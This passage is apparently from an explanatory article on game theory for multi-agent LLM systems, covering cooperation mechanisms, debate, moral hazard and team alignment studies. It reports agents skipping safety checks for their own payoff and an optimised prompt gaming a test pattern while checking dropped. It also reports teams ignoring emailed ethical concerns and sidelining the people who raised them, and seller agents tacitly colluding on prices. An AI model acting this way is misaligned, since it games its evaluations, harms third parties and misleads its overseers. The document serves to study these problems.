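| Only agent 1 switches to the direct route | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |

When all three take the detour, an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to switch, since the total would stay at 27. A selfish agent would switch to save itself a minute. If the other two did the same in turn, the group would reach the best arrangement in three moves.

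Chen and colleagues explain that an altruistic agent also counts the disruption its move would cause, so more arrangements are stable, including some very bad ones and some very good ones. In linear congestion games, the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum, so when agents are fully altruistic (α = 1), at least one equilibrium is optimal.

Fully altruistic agents on the detour all want the same result. They are stuck only because each considers what would happen if it alone switched, so a message proposing that everyone switch could be enough to solve this coordination problem.

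### Where more concern helps

These are some of the results that Chen and colleagues prove or cite for different kinds of game when all agents have the same α:

| What the agents do | Price of anarchy | As α rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Split the price of shared services | n/(1 − α) | Rises from n without limit |
| Use sets of services with linear delays | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | Rises from 2.5 to 3 |
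| Choose what to cover, with less benefit from overlapping work | 2 | Stays the same |
| Choose one server each from the same list, with linear delays | 4/(3 + α) | Falls from 1.33 to 1 |
| Use sets of services with linear delays, as a very large number of tiny users | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | Falls from 1.33 to 1 |

The third row covers valid utility games. Suppose one agent can review file A or file B, while a second can review file A or do nothing. If the first reviews A and the second does nothing, one file gets reviewed instead of two. The total would still be one if only the first agent switched to B, or if only the second switched to reviewing A, so caring more about the total makes no difference.

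The fourth row assumes that agents do not randomise. If five agents each pick one of five identical servers at random, and the delay at a server equals its number of users, their total delay averages 9, compared with 5 when each server has one agent. Chen and colleagues prove that choosing at random in this way is an equilibrium at every level of altruism. Concern for the group therefore doesn't prevent the crowding described in the previous section.

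A price of anarchy is the worst case over all games of one kind, so it does not predict what a particular group will do. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism improves or worsens such systems. The results mainly give a designer a reason to check whether one agent can improve the total by acting alone. If not, the agents need a way to move together, which raising λ will not provide.

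### Groups with mixed levels of concern

The table assumes that all agents have equal concern for the group, which is unlikely when they have different owners. How concern is distributed can matter as much as its average level. In one model, a very large number of tiny users each choose one server from the same list, and each server's delay is a linear function of its load. If every user has α = ½, the total delay at equilibrium is at most 7% above the minimum. If half the users are fully altruistic (α = 1) and half are fully selfish (α = 0), it can be up to 14% above. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a given average α, their bound is best when all users have the same α and worst when each user is either fully altruistic or fully selfish.

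No such bound exists when users choose routes through a general network. Chen and colleagues cite a result that the price of anarchy can grow without limit in a mix of altruists and selfish users, even if the altruists are a large majority. Hill and Brown (2024) point out in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that altruists can also make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish. They look for conditions that rule this out in networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side.

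Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, find that congestion games with altruistic agents often have no equilibrium in which every agent makes a fixed choice, so the agents may keep changing their choices. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. When delays are linear, however, one always exists.

### What happens when some owners refuse

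At the shared tool, mixed concern produces a simpler problem. Suppose that an owner refuses to adopt the rule and sets λ to 0, so its agent always sends the maximum of ten requests. The other agents keep λ above 0.85 and divide any remaining capacity equally. The following figures are an illustration calculated from the payoff formula with β = 1.6, not experimental results:

| Owners who refuse | Payoff of each refuser | Payoff of each follower | Welfare |
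|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 6.8 | −3.2 | 14 |
| 4 | 3.6 | −6.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | – | 2 |

An owner always gains by refusing to follow the rule. If the other four follow it, refusing raises the owner's payoff from 4 to 10. If the other four refuse, it raises the payoff from −6.4 to 0.4, because a follower sends nothing but still bears its share of the damage. Yet if all five refuse, each gets 0.4 instead of 4. The social weight removes this dilemma among the agents, but owners face it again when they choose their own λ.

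The first two refusals leave welfare at 20 because the followers make room, so someone monitoring only the total load would not notice these refusals. The followers' restraint protects the service but also makes refusing more profitable.

Under the selection procedure from the previous section, the followers would not reduce their requests quite enough to offset the refuser's. Each follower assumes that the other four agents send the average, but when one of those four is the refuser, they send more than that. If fractional requests are allowed and the forecast settles, each follower sends about 2.9 requests instead of 2.5. The total is then about 21.4, so the tool stays slightly overloaded even though four of the five agents have a high λ.

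A single operator that runs all five agents doesn't face this dilemma. It receives the total payoff, so it compares 20 with 2 and sets λ high for every agent. A company with only four of the five would not want to overload the tool, because each excess request would earn it 1 point but do it 1.28 points of damage. But it would still gain by using all 20 requests itself and leaving the fifth agent with none.

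### The prompt as a strategy

The same problem arises when owners ask for restraint in a prompt instead of setting λ. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025), each player's strategy is the prompt they choose for a fixed model, so an equilibrium is a pair of prompts where neither player gains by changing only their own.

Zhu proves that at least one equilibrium exists when two players each have a finite list of prompts and the models stay fixed. Every pair of prompts then has definite expected payoffs, so the players face an ordinary finite game. They may have to choose among their prompts at random, because there might be no equilibrium in which each player uses a single fixed prompt. The theorem does not show that the players will find an equilibrium or that it will be good for them.

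The search-service dilemma from the first section shows how bad it can be. Let p be the probability that a prompt makes an owner's agent hold back, and q the same probability for the other owner's agent. If the agents choose independently, the first owner's expected payoff is

1 + 3q − p.

Whatever q is, the owner does better with a lower p. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt asking for restraint makes an agent hold back 95% of the time and a prompt asking for speed does so 10% of the time:

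| | Second owner asks for restraint | Second owner asks for speed |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner asks for restraint** | 2.90, 2.90 | 0.35, 3.75 |
| **First owner asks for speed** | 3.75, 0.35 | 1.20, 1.20 |

Both owners ask for speed and get 1.20 each. A model that follows instructions more reliably does not help, because it also follows the request for speed more reliably.

Zhu notes that having more prompts to choose from never hurts a player whose opponent's behaviour is fixed, but can hurt one whose opponent can respond. In the example, restricting the owners' choices would help both of them. If the model held back at least 80% of the time whatever its prompt said, each owner would choose the most selfish prompt available and still get 2.60. A vendor could therefore improve the outcome by making its model hard to turn selfish, as long as the owners did not switch to a competitor's model.

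Owners may also choose strategically whose interests their agents serve. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models agents that each decide how much to align with different groups of people. In a social media setting, it found that some groups could end up ignored by every agent, particularly when the agents used reasoning models. The paper proposes preventing this by using the equilibrium calculation to adjust the agents' targets, but someone has to be able to adjust them for all the agents. Five separate owners have no such authority over one another, so they would need an agreement that makes refusing the adjustments unprofitable.

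## Promises, contracts, mediators and repeated play

An agreement of this kind changes the consequences of an agent's actions, whereas a prompt or a social weight changes the agent's goals. In the search-service dilemma, an agent that gives enough weight to the other's payoff holds back even though sending more requests would earn it 4 instead of 3. A fine of 2 for sending more leaves the agent as selfish as before but reduces that 4 to 2. If the other agent also sends more, sending more earns −1 and holding back earns 0. Holding back is therefore best for a selfish agent too, whatever its owner wrote in the prompt about the others. Neither method changes the model's weights, but a fine works only if somebody can detect the extra requests and collect the money.

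### Talk that binds no one

The weakest kind of agreement is a promise that nobody enforces, which economists call cheap talk. It can help agents agree on a file format, but it doesn't remove the incentive to defect in a social dilemma, so *CoopEval* does not test it. Talk did reduce overuse in GovSim, but the agents met every month and saw one another's catches, so breaking a promise had consequences.

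Chicken lies between the two. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. With illustrative payoffs:

| | Second swerves | Second stays |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **First stays** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one driver swerves and the other stays. Both want to avoid a crash, but each also has a reason to announce "I'm staying" and hope the other gives way.

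Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, had copies of Gemma 3 12B play Chicken and asked them to reach one of these equilibria. The players' messages were coherent and reasonable, but even several rounds of talk did not reliably lead to an equilibrium. Huh and Mohapatra then added another model as a game designer, which could insert statements into the players' prompts and change the number of rounds of talk. The players reached the equilibria consistently only after the designer was fine-tuned, so this solution still requires retraining one model.

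A simpler remedy is a coin toss that both drivers can see. On heads the first driver swerves and the second stays, and on tails they switch roles. Suppose the coin lands heads and each driver expects the other to follow it. The first gets 1 by swerving and 0 by staying, while the second gets 3 by staying and 2 by swerving. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, and each averages 2. If they randomise separately, as the remaining equilibrium requires, they crash a quarter of the time and average 1.5. The coin doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is better whichever side lands up.

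Better reasoning about the game does not remove this limit. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models in ten classic games and in negotiations over how to divide goods. The models often departed from rational play, especially in large games. Giving them written procedures, such as first looking for an action that is best whatever the other player does, improved their choices and made them harder to exploit in negotiations. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, that procedure leads to defection.

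*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays agents' decisions with the partner's message removed, replaced by irrelevant text or attributed to the wrong agent, and calculates how likely the agent is to switch actions from one round to the next. The replays separate the effect of a message from that of having any extra text in the prompt. However, the likelihood of switching doesn't measure cooperation, since a pair that defects in every round would count as perfectly stable.

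### Debate about a shared question

Agents that discuss a question with a right answer have no promise to break, since they all want the same result. In multi-agent debate, each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, the group takes a majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with voting on the first answers and skipping the debate. They used five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions:

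| Model | One agent | Best of nine debate formats | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

In arithmetic, voting alone gave Qwen 99%, while the debates scored between 43% and 84%.

The paper explains this with a model in which an agent counts answers. Suppose an agent's belief has a total weight of S, of which a share p is on the correct answer. It reads m answers and adds one unit of weight to an option each time that option appears. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, it expects mp of the answers to be correct. Its expected new belief is

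(Sp + mp) / (S + m) = p.

A single debate may move an agent's belief towards the truth or away from it, but on average the belief stays the same, a process called a martingale. Voting does raise accuracy. If five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If a debate first leads all five to the same answer without making them more accurate, the vote changes nothing and the group is right only 60% of the time.

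The model's weakness is that its agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the result with an earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which a response that strongly fits the truth makes the next round more accurate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence tracks correctness. More varied first answers also help by improving the odds before the debate begins. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result by training models to criticise what they read, which changes their weights. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that real debates can depart from the neutral pattern, and that debate helps most when the first answers leave the most room for improvement.

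Choi and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training. In one, an agent keeps its answer if that answer matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved the debates, but the best average was about 76.3%, slightly below voting alone. The experiments used small models from 2024, and newer ones may judge arguments better. A designer can check whether debate beats voting with little extra work, because every debate begins with the answers needed for a vote.

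### Four dilemmas and six models

For agents whose interests conflict, *CoopEval* compares four ways of changing the consequences of selfish play: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All of them leave the original actions available and add no payoff from outside. The benchmark uses these dilemmas:

| Game | Choice | Payoff if all are selfish | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
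| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 1 | 2 |
| Public goods, three players | Keep a token, or pay it into a pot that grows by half and is shared equally | 1 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Name a price from 2 to 5; the lower price p earns p + 2 and the higher one earns p − 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Trust game | One player decides whether to invest $4 more, the other whether to share the returns | 4 | 10 |

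In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players who both name 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by naming 4. The same reasoning leads from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. In the trust game, the second player always earns more by keeping the returns, so a first player who foresees this doesn't invest.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash without it. Every combination of models played every game three times, except in the reputation games, which rotated partners. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. Each prompt included an instruction to maximise the agent's own points and used neutral labels in place of the names of the games and actions, though Gemini still recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma in one published example.

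### Repetition and reputation

Under repetition, the same players meet again:

1. Everyone chooses an action at the same time.
2. Each agent sees what all the players did in the last three rounds.
3. The game continues with a probability of 80%.

Every game lasted 15 rounds, with later rounds given less weight, to reduce the role of luck. As calculated earlier for the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation when the chance of continuing is at least 50%, so 80% is well above the minimum.

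Under reputation, agents change partners at random after every round. An agent that suffers a defection may never meet the defector again, so punishment has to come from the defector's future partners. In the simpler version, each agent sees its new partner's recent rounds but cannot tell whether a partner that defected was being greedy or punishing a defector. The extended version therefore also shows what the partner's earlier opponents had done before, and what those opponents' own opponents had done. With this information, an agent can follow a rule under which players lose their good standing only by defecting against someone in good standing.

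### Mediators

A mediator in this benchmark acts for any player that delegates its choice. It can choose a different action depending on how many players have delegated, and everyone knows its plan in advance. The agents design it themselves:

1. Each agent proposes a plan that names an action for every possible number of delegating players.
2. The agents approve or reject each proposal, and the one with the most approvals wins. Ties are broken at random.
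3. Each agent either delegates or chooses its own action.
4. The mediator plays for those that delegated.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. These are a player's payoffs:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

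Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates. This requires no payments, and neither player has to trust the other. The mediator must defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated instead, the other player would get 3 by defecting but only 2 by delegating, and so would have a reason to defect.

### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

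The agents propose contracts and vote on them in the same way. A contract sets a payment for each action, which a player who takes that action either receives from the others or pays to them. Each agent then decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.

Suppose that a player who defects must pay t to the other. The payoffs become:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
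|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **First defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

When both defect, the two payments cancel out. If the second player cooperates, the first does at least as well by cooperating when 2 ≥ 3 − t, which means t ≥ 1. The condition is the same if the second player defects. Any payment above 1 therefore makes cooperation the best response whatever the other player does. With t = 2, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting in both cases. Neither player pays if both cooperate, so the contract can work without any payments being made.

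Requiring everyone to sign also solves the problem in the previous section, where one owner gained by leaving restraint to the other four. Suppose the five owners of the search service agree to a contract that sets a fee of 0.7 for each request above four, paid to the other four owners. With β = 1.6, an extra request on a full service earns its sender 0.68, which is less than the fee. An agent sending fewer than four pays no fee for one more request, so it always gains by sending it. The only equilibrium under the contract is for each agent to send exactly four, even if every agent is selfish. If one agent has no work, the others can still use its share, because a request that causes no overload is worth 1, which is more than the fee.

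An owner who declines to sign cancels the contract for everyone, which returns the service to the selfish equilibrium, where each owner gets 0.4 instead of 4. The drawback is that each owner could use this veto to hold out for better terms. Requiring consent to the payments also matters. *CoopEval* cites a result that players who can commit to payments only unilaterally will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

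### What the theorem promises

The benchmark's theorem covers all four mechanisms. If a combination of actions gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game does, then under each mechanism there is an equilibrium in which the players get those higher payoffs. For repetition and the extended version of reputation, the chance of continuing must be high enough.

The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning the strategies remain best responses after any sequence of events, including a defection. This rules out empty threats. In the proof, everyone plays the better actions until somebody deviates, and then everyone returns to the original equilibrium, where nobody gains by acting differently. For mediation and contracts, everyone proposes the same suitable plan, approves only that plan, and plays the original equilibrium if a different plan wins.

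The theorem guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. For example, an agent gains nothing by signing a contract that all the others will reject. The agents in the experiment also see only three rounds of history. For limited histories, the paper proves only that cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium if the history is long enough. The threats behind that cooperation may not be credible.

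### What the models did

In the table below, 0% is the average payoff when everyone plays selfishly, and 100% is the average when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, extended | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, simple | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
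| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Contracts and mediation did best on average. The agents usually found a workable plan because one good proposal was enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the token, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which explains much of why mediation had a lower average than contracts.

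When partners changed, average cooperation fell from 59% under repetition to 32% under simple reputation. It fell further, to 23%, with the extended history, although the theorem depends on that history. Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. In follow-up tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing fewer past rounds tended to help. The models seem to have had trouble using the histories, which nest one agent's record inside another's.

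The last column shows a simulation in which owners switch to models with higher payoffs. Each model starts with an equal share of the population, and the more successful models gain share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection removes the more cooperative agents and welfare falls. Cooperation becomes almost universal under repetition, mediation or contracts, because selection then removes the agents that handle the mechanism badly. This is encouraging for groups whose owners care only about their own results. However, the simulation changes only how common each model is, so it doesn't test models trained to exploit a mechanism.

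High averages can also hide unequal results. In the trust game, the two players together receive 20 points whenever the first invests, even if the second keeps everything. The 89% under repetition therefore measures how often the first player invested, not whether the second shared the returns. Contracts can move payoffs from one agent to another. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had kept their token. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from full cooperation. These figures varied widely between the three repeats, but they show that an agent can sign a contract and end up worse off.

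Contracts can also be more complicated than a problem requires. In a stag hunt, two agents do best when both choose the riskier option, and neither gains by abandoning the other. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

### Mediators that learn

In *CoopEval*, the agents know all the payoffs when they design a mediator. The designer of a real system often doesn't know them, and could train the mediator instead. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a controller that decides when to intervene in a repeated game, with the group's welfare as its only reward. The playing models are not retrained, so this is another of the borderline cases from the first section. The controller learned to intervene where the agents struggled to coordinate and to stay passive where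 they managed alone. It did better than a controller that never intervened or one that always did, and matched handwritten mediators of middling quality. It worked much less well when the players' prompts changed, so an owner who edits a prompt may need to retrain it.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, prove that a mediator can steer agents towards the equilibrium that is best for the mediator without knowing their payoffs. The mediator recommends actions, promises non-negative payments, and observes only the outcome of each game, from which it learns which rewards would change the agents' choices. Over T rounds, the gap between the actual result and the mediator's best equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), and the average payment roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8). Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many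 rounds, and halving the average payment about 256 times as many. The proof covers agents that adapt to incentives, which a language model with fixed weights may do only imperfectly. The mediator also steers towards whatever goal its designer sets, which may not be the group's welfare.

### What enforcement needs

*CoopEval*'s software monitors every action, carries out every plan and transfers points between players without fail. Outside a benchmark, someone has to provide a system that does all three.

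The relevant actions must be observable. The search service can count the requests from each account, which is enough to charge a fee. But a contract against misleading messages would be hard to write, because the parties would first have to agree on what counts as misleading. Reputation also requires stable identities, because otherwise an owner could escape a bad record by registering the agent under a new name.

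The parties need a mediator they trust to apply the rules. The operator of the search service is an obvious candidate because it already meters the requests. But if it earns money from each request, it has a reason to tolerate overload. Publishing the mediator's plan helps only if the owners can check that the operator follows it.

Contracts also need payoffs that can be transferred. An owner can pay a fine in money, but cannot hand over a finished task that is useful only to that owner. The fine must also be collectable. If a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 and the contract can collect only its deposit of 0.5, the contract does not deter it. Finally, the agent must take the fine into account. A model loses nothing when its owner pays, so the owner has to include the fine in the agent's instructions or in the formula that chooses its actions. Mediation doesn't need transfers, but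 the owners must give the mediator control over their agents' actions.

### Hidden effort

Some of the most useful actions, such as carefully checking another agent's work, are hard to observe. If one agent has to do the work of checking but the whole team benefits, that agent may skip it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turns the problem into a text game. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can either answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a cost k to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe. It can then post a warning. In a simplified version with a scripted partner, the check guarantees a team reward worth 1 in total, of which the agent receives a share α. Checking pays for the agent when

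α ≥ 0.35 + k,

while the team as a whole gains whenever 1 is greater than 0.35 + k. If k is 0.3 and the two agents split the reward equally, a check costs 0.65 and brings the team 1, but the agent that does it receives only 0.5.

Several models followed this incentive closely. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost identically. Claude Fable 5 instead checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so reduced its own payoff, sometimes giving as its reason that this would protect its partner from the unsafe option. But in the full game without a scripted partner, it checked 56% of the time when a check was free and 6% when a check cost 0.15, so an owner cannot assume that generosity in one setting will carry over to another.

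Giving the checker a larger share of the reward is one remedy, but rewarding results can encourage shortcuts. Malenfant used an automatic optimiser to rewrite the prompts of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the game's score. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while checking fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in the test cases always had the highest visible value, and the new prompts led the agents to choose the option with the second-highest value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With the original prompt, the model succeeded in 89% and 100% of these cases, respectively.

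Paying for each check would not solve the problem either, since an agent could collect the fee and ignore what it learned. Malenfant instead creates sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, and replays them with and without the check. A prompt earns credit only if the agent checks in every case of a set and the check improves the result each time. Agents given prompts chosen this way kept checking when the regularity changed, although the open-weight models still often failed to act on the warnings. The method needs a simulation in which the designer controls the hidden facts, so a designer can use it to select prompts before deployment, but an owner cannot use it to judge whether a particular check in live work was worth paying for.

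## Why well-behaved agents can still produce a bad result

The agents in Malenfant's game skipped checks when checking lowered their net payoff. But even when each agent behaves well, a team can neglect a check that no agent gains by skipping and that the same model would have made if it had been working alone.

### One agent and a team of the same model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten tasks required a consulting proposal, and each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, the task was to advise a regional bank on increasing its profit margins, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed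 one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal.

In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a software project among coders who approved one another's code. One team had to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible, using a collection in which false stories were the most popular. Another had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

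A language model graded the proposals for business value and for adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In the software tasks, the ethics score depended on how many false articles the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. These are the estimated differences between a team and a single agent, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Task | Business score, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
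|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better at business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Single agents refused unethical requests more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this accounts for only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks. Human raters who did not know how each proposal was produced gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and teams 0.38.

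The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed to a proposal without considering whether it was ethical, while an agent working alone saw the whole problem. Second, some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then left the senders out of later emails. In one run of the news task, a coder proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm.

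### Divided responsibility

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, repeated these tasks with five Claude models and tried to close the gap. In the software tasks, a project manager split the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the budget covers treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 have sepsis. Every program must therefore fall short of at least one goal.

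Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. Safety here means the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points higher that share was for a single agent, and for a team with the most reliable remedy, than for an ordinary team.

| Model | Sepsis, single agent | Sepsis, team with remedy | News, single agent | News, team with remedy |
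|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +84.2 | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +29.0 | +16.6 | +15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +36.1 | +12.0 | +4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +19.1 | +13.8 | +11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +10.9 | +14.6 | +10.4 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's behaviour alone, or from the same team's results on a different task.

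Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents kept to their own modules, so they were less likely to test the finished program on real data, or to fix it when they saw it missing sepsis cases. Staying within an assigned role is usually good behaviour, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can also do damage, but here no agent was assigned the safety of the whole program.

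The remedy has two parts. The project manager writes down the safety requirements for the whole system and gives them to every coder. The manager also makes one coder the safety lead, who is responsible for the finished program and may change any file. Neither part was reliable alone. In the news task, a lead without the written requirements made no difference with Sonnet 4.6 and lowered safety by 5.6 points with Opus 4.1.

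Obvious alternatives, including a group chat, peer review and even safety-focused reviews, did not reliably close the gap. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not work either, as diffusion of responsibility would predict.

With Opus 4.6, the remedy recovered only about a third of the gap in the news task. The explanation also fits that task less well, since differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it account statistically for only 16% of the single agent's advantage on news, compared with 84% on sepsis. Even the 84% doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the advantage, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them.

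A higher safety score is also not always better. A program that treats everyone catches every case of sepsis, but it spends $4,000 on each patient. Mythos Preview teams with the remedy were more cautious than an ordinary single agent, though still within the range set by testing a single agent with and without a safety reminder. Whether that much caution is desirable depends on how one weighs missed cases against cost.

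### The order of speaking

A team can also reach a different decision when the same agents speak in a different order. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents judge 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. Only the order of the agents changed between runs.

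| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Even for Llama 70B, at least 1,250 applicants would get a different decision under the most lenient order than under the strictest. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. (These figures come from the study's detailed results. Its main text also gives narrower ranges, including 14 points for the 70B model.)

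Agents running the larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake. Agents running the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of mistakes. A committee of four large-model agents therefore offered close to a single opinion, and the first speaker influenced it most.

When the agents judge each application separately and a fifth model combines their answers, order has no effect. But with Llama 3B, the combined system approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With Llama 70B, it still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

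### Structure or model

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents interact and not on the scale or alignment of the model. Their results support the claim about interaction better than the claim about the model. The effect of order shrank from 59 points to about 22 with the larger models, although they argue that scale does not reduce it. The separate judgements failed with one model and worked with another, so the model also mattered there. The study measured approval rates for one kind of decision, using models from 2024, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about safety.

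Other studies suggest that the model matters more. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and connections, and found that the ethics gap did not depend strongly on any of these. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly eliminated the gap in two of the three settings. The GPT models they tested showed no consistent gap, but this is not reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

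In the sepsis software task, the choice of model explained 5% of the variation in safety, and the team's set-up explained a further 16%. In the news software task, the model explained 24% and the set-up 6%.

The result can also depend on the subject and the language. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), copies of one model repeatedly saw one another's opinions and restated their own. If a large enough majority held an opinion at the start, the group could keep it, even though it would have rejected that opinion from an even split. On one of the questions where this happened, it did not happen with Llama 3.1 8B. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that adding agents with alignment instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. Across 16 languages, harmful behaviour rose in eight and fell in eight.

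These results rule out a general ranking of structure and model. A developer has to test the model, the team and the task together, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

### Sellers that cooperate

In all of these cases, the group fell short of a standard its developers wanted it to meet. A group can also harm people outside it while doing exactly what its owners want. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional AI* that collusion between selling agents can arise without any fault in the agents, because each successfully pursues the goal it was given.

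Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model acting as sellers. In each round, each seller set a price for a product that cost it $1 to supply. Each could see up to 100 earlier rounds, including the other's prices, but they could not exchange messages. They were instructed to maximise long-term profit, with a discount factor of 0.95, and the instructions did not mention collusion. Over ten runs, they settled at an average price of $1.80. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone, is $1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about $1.92.

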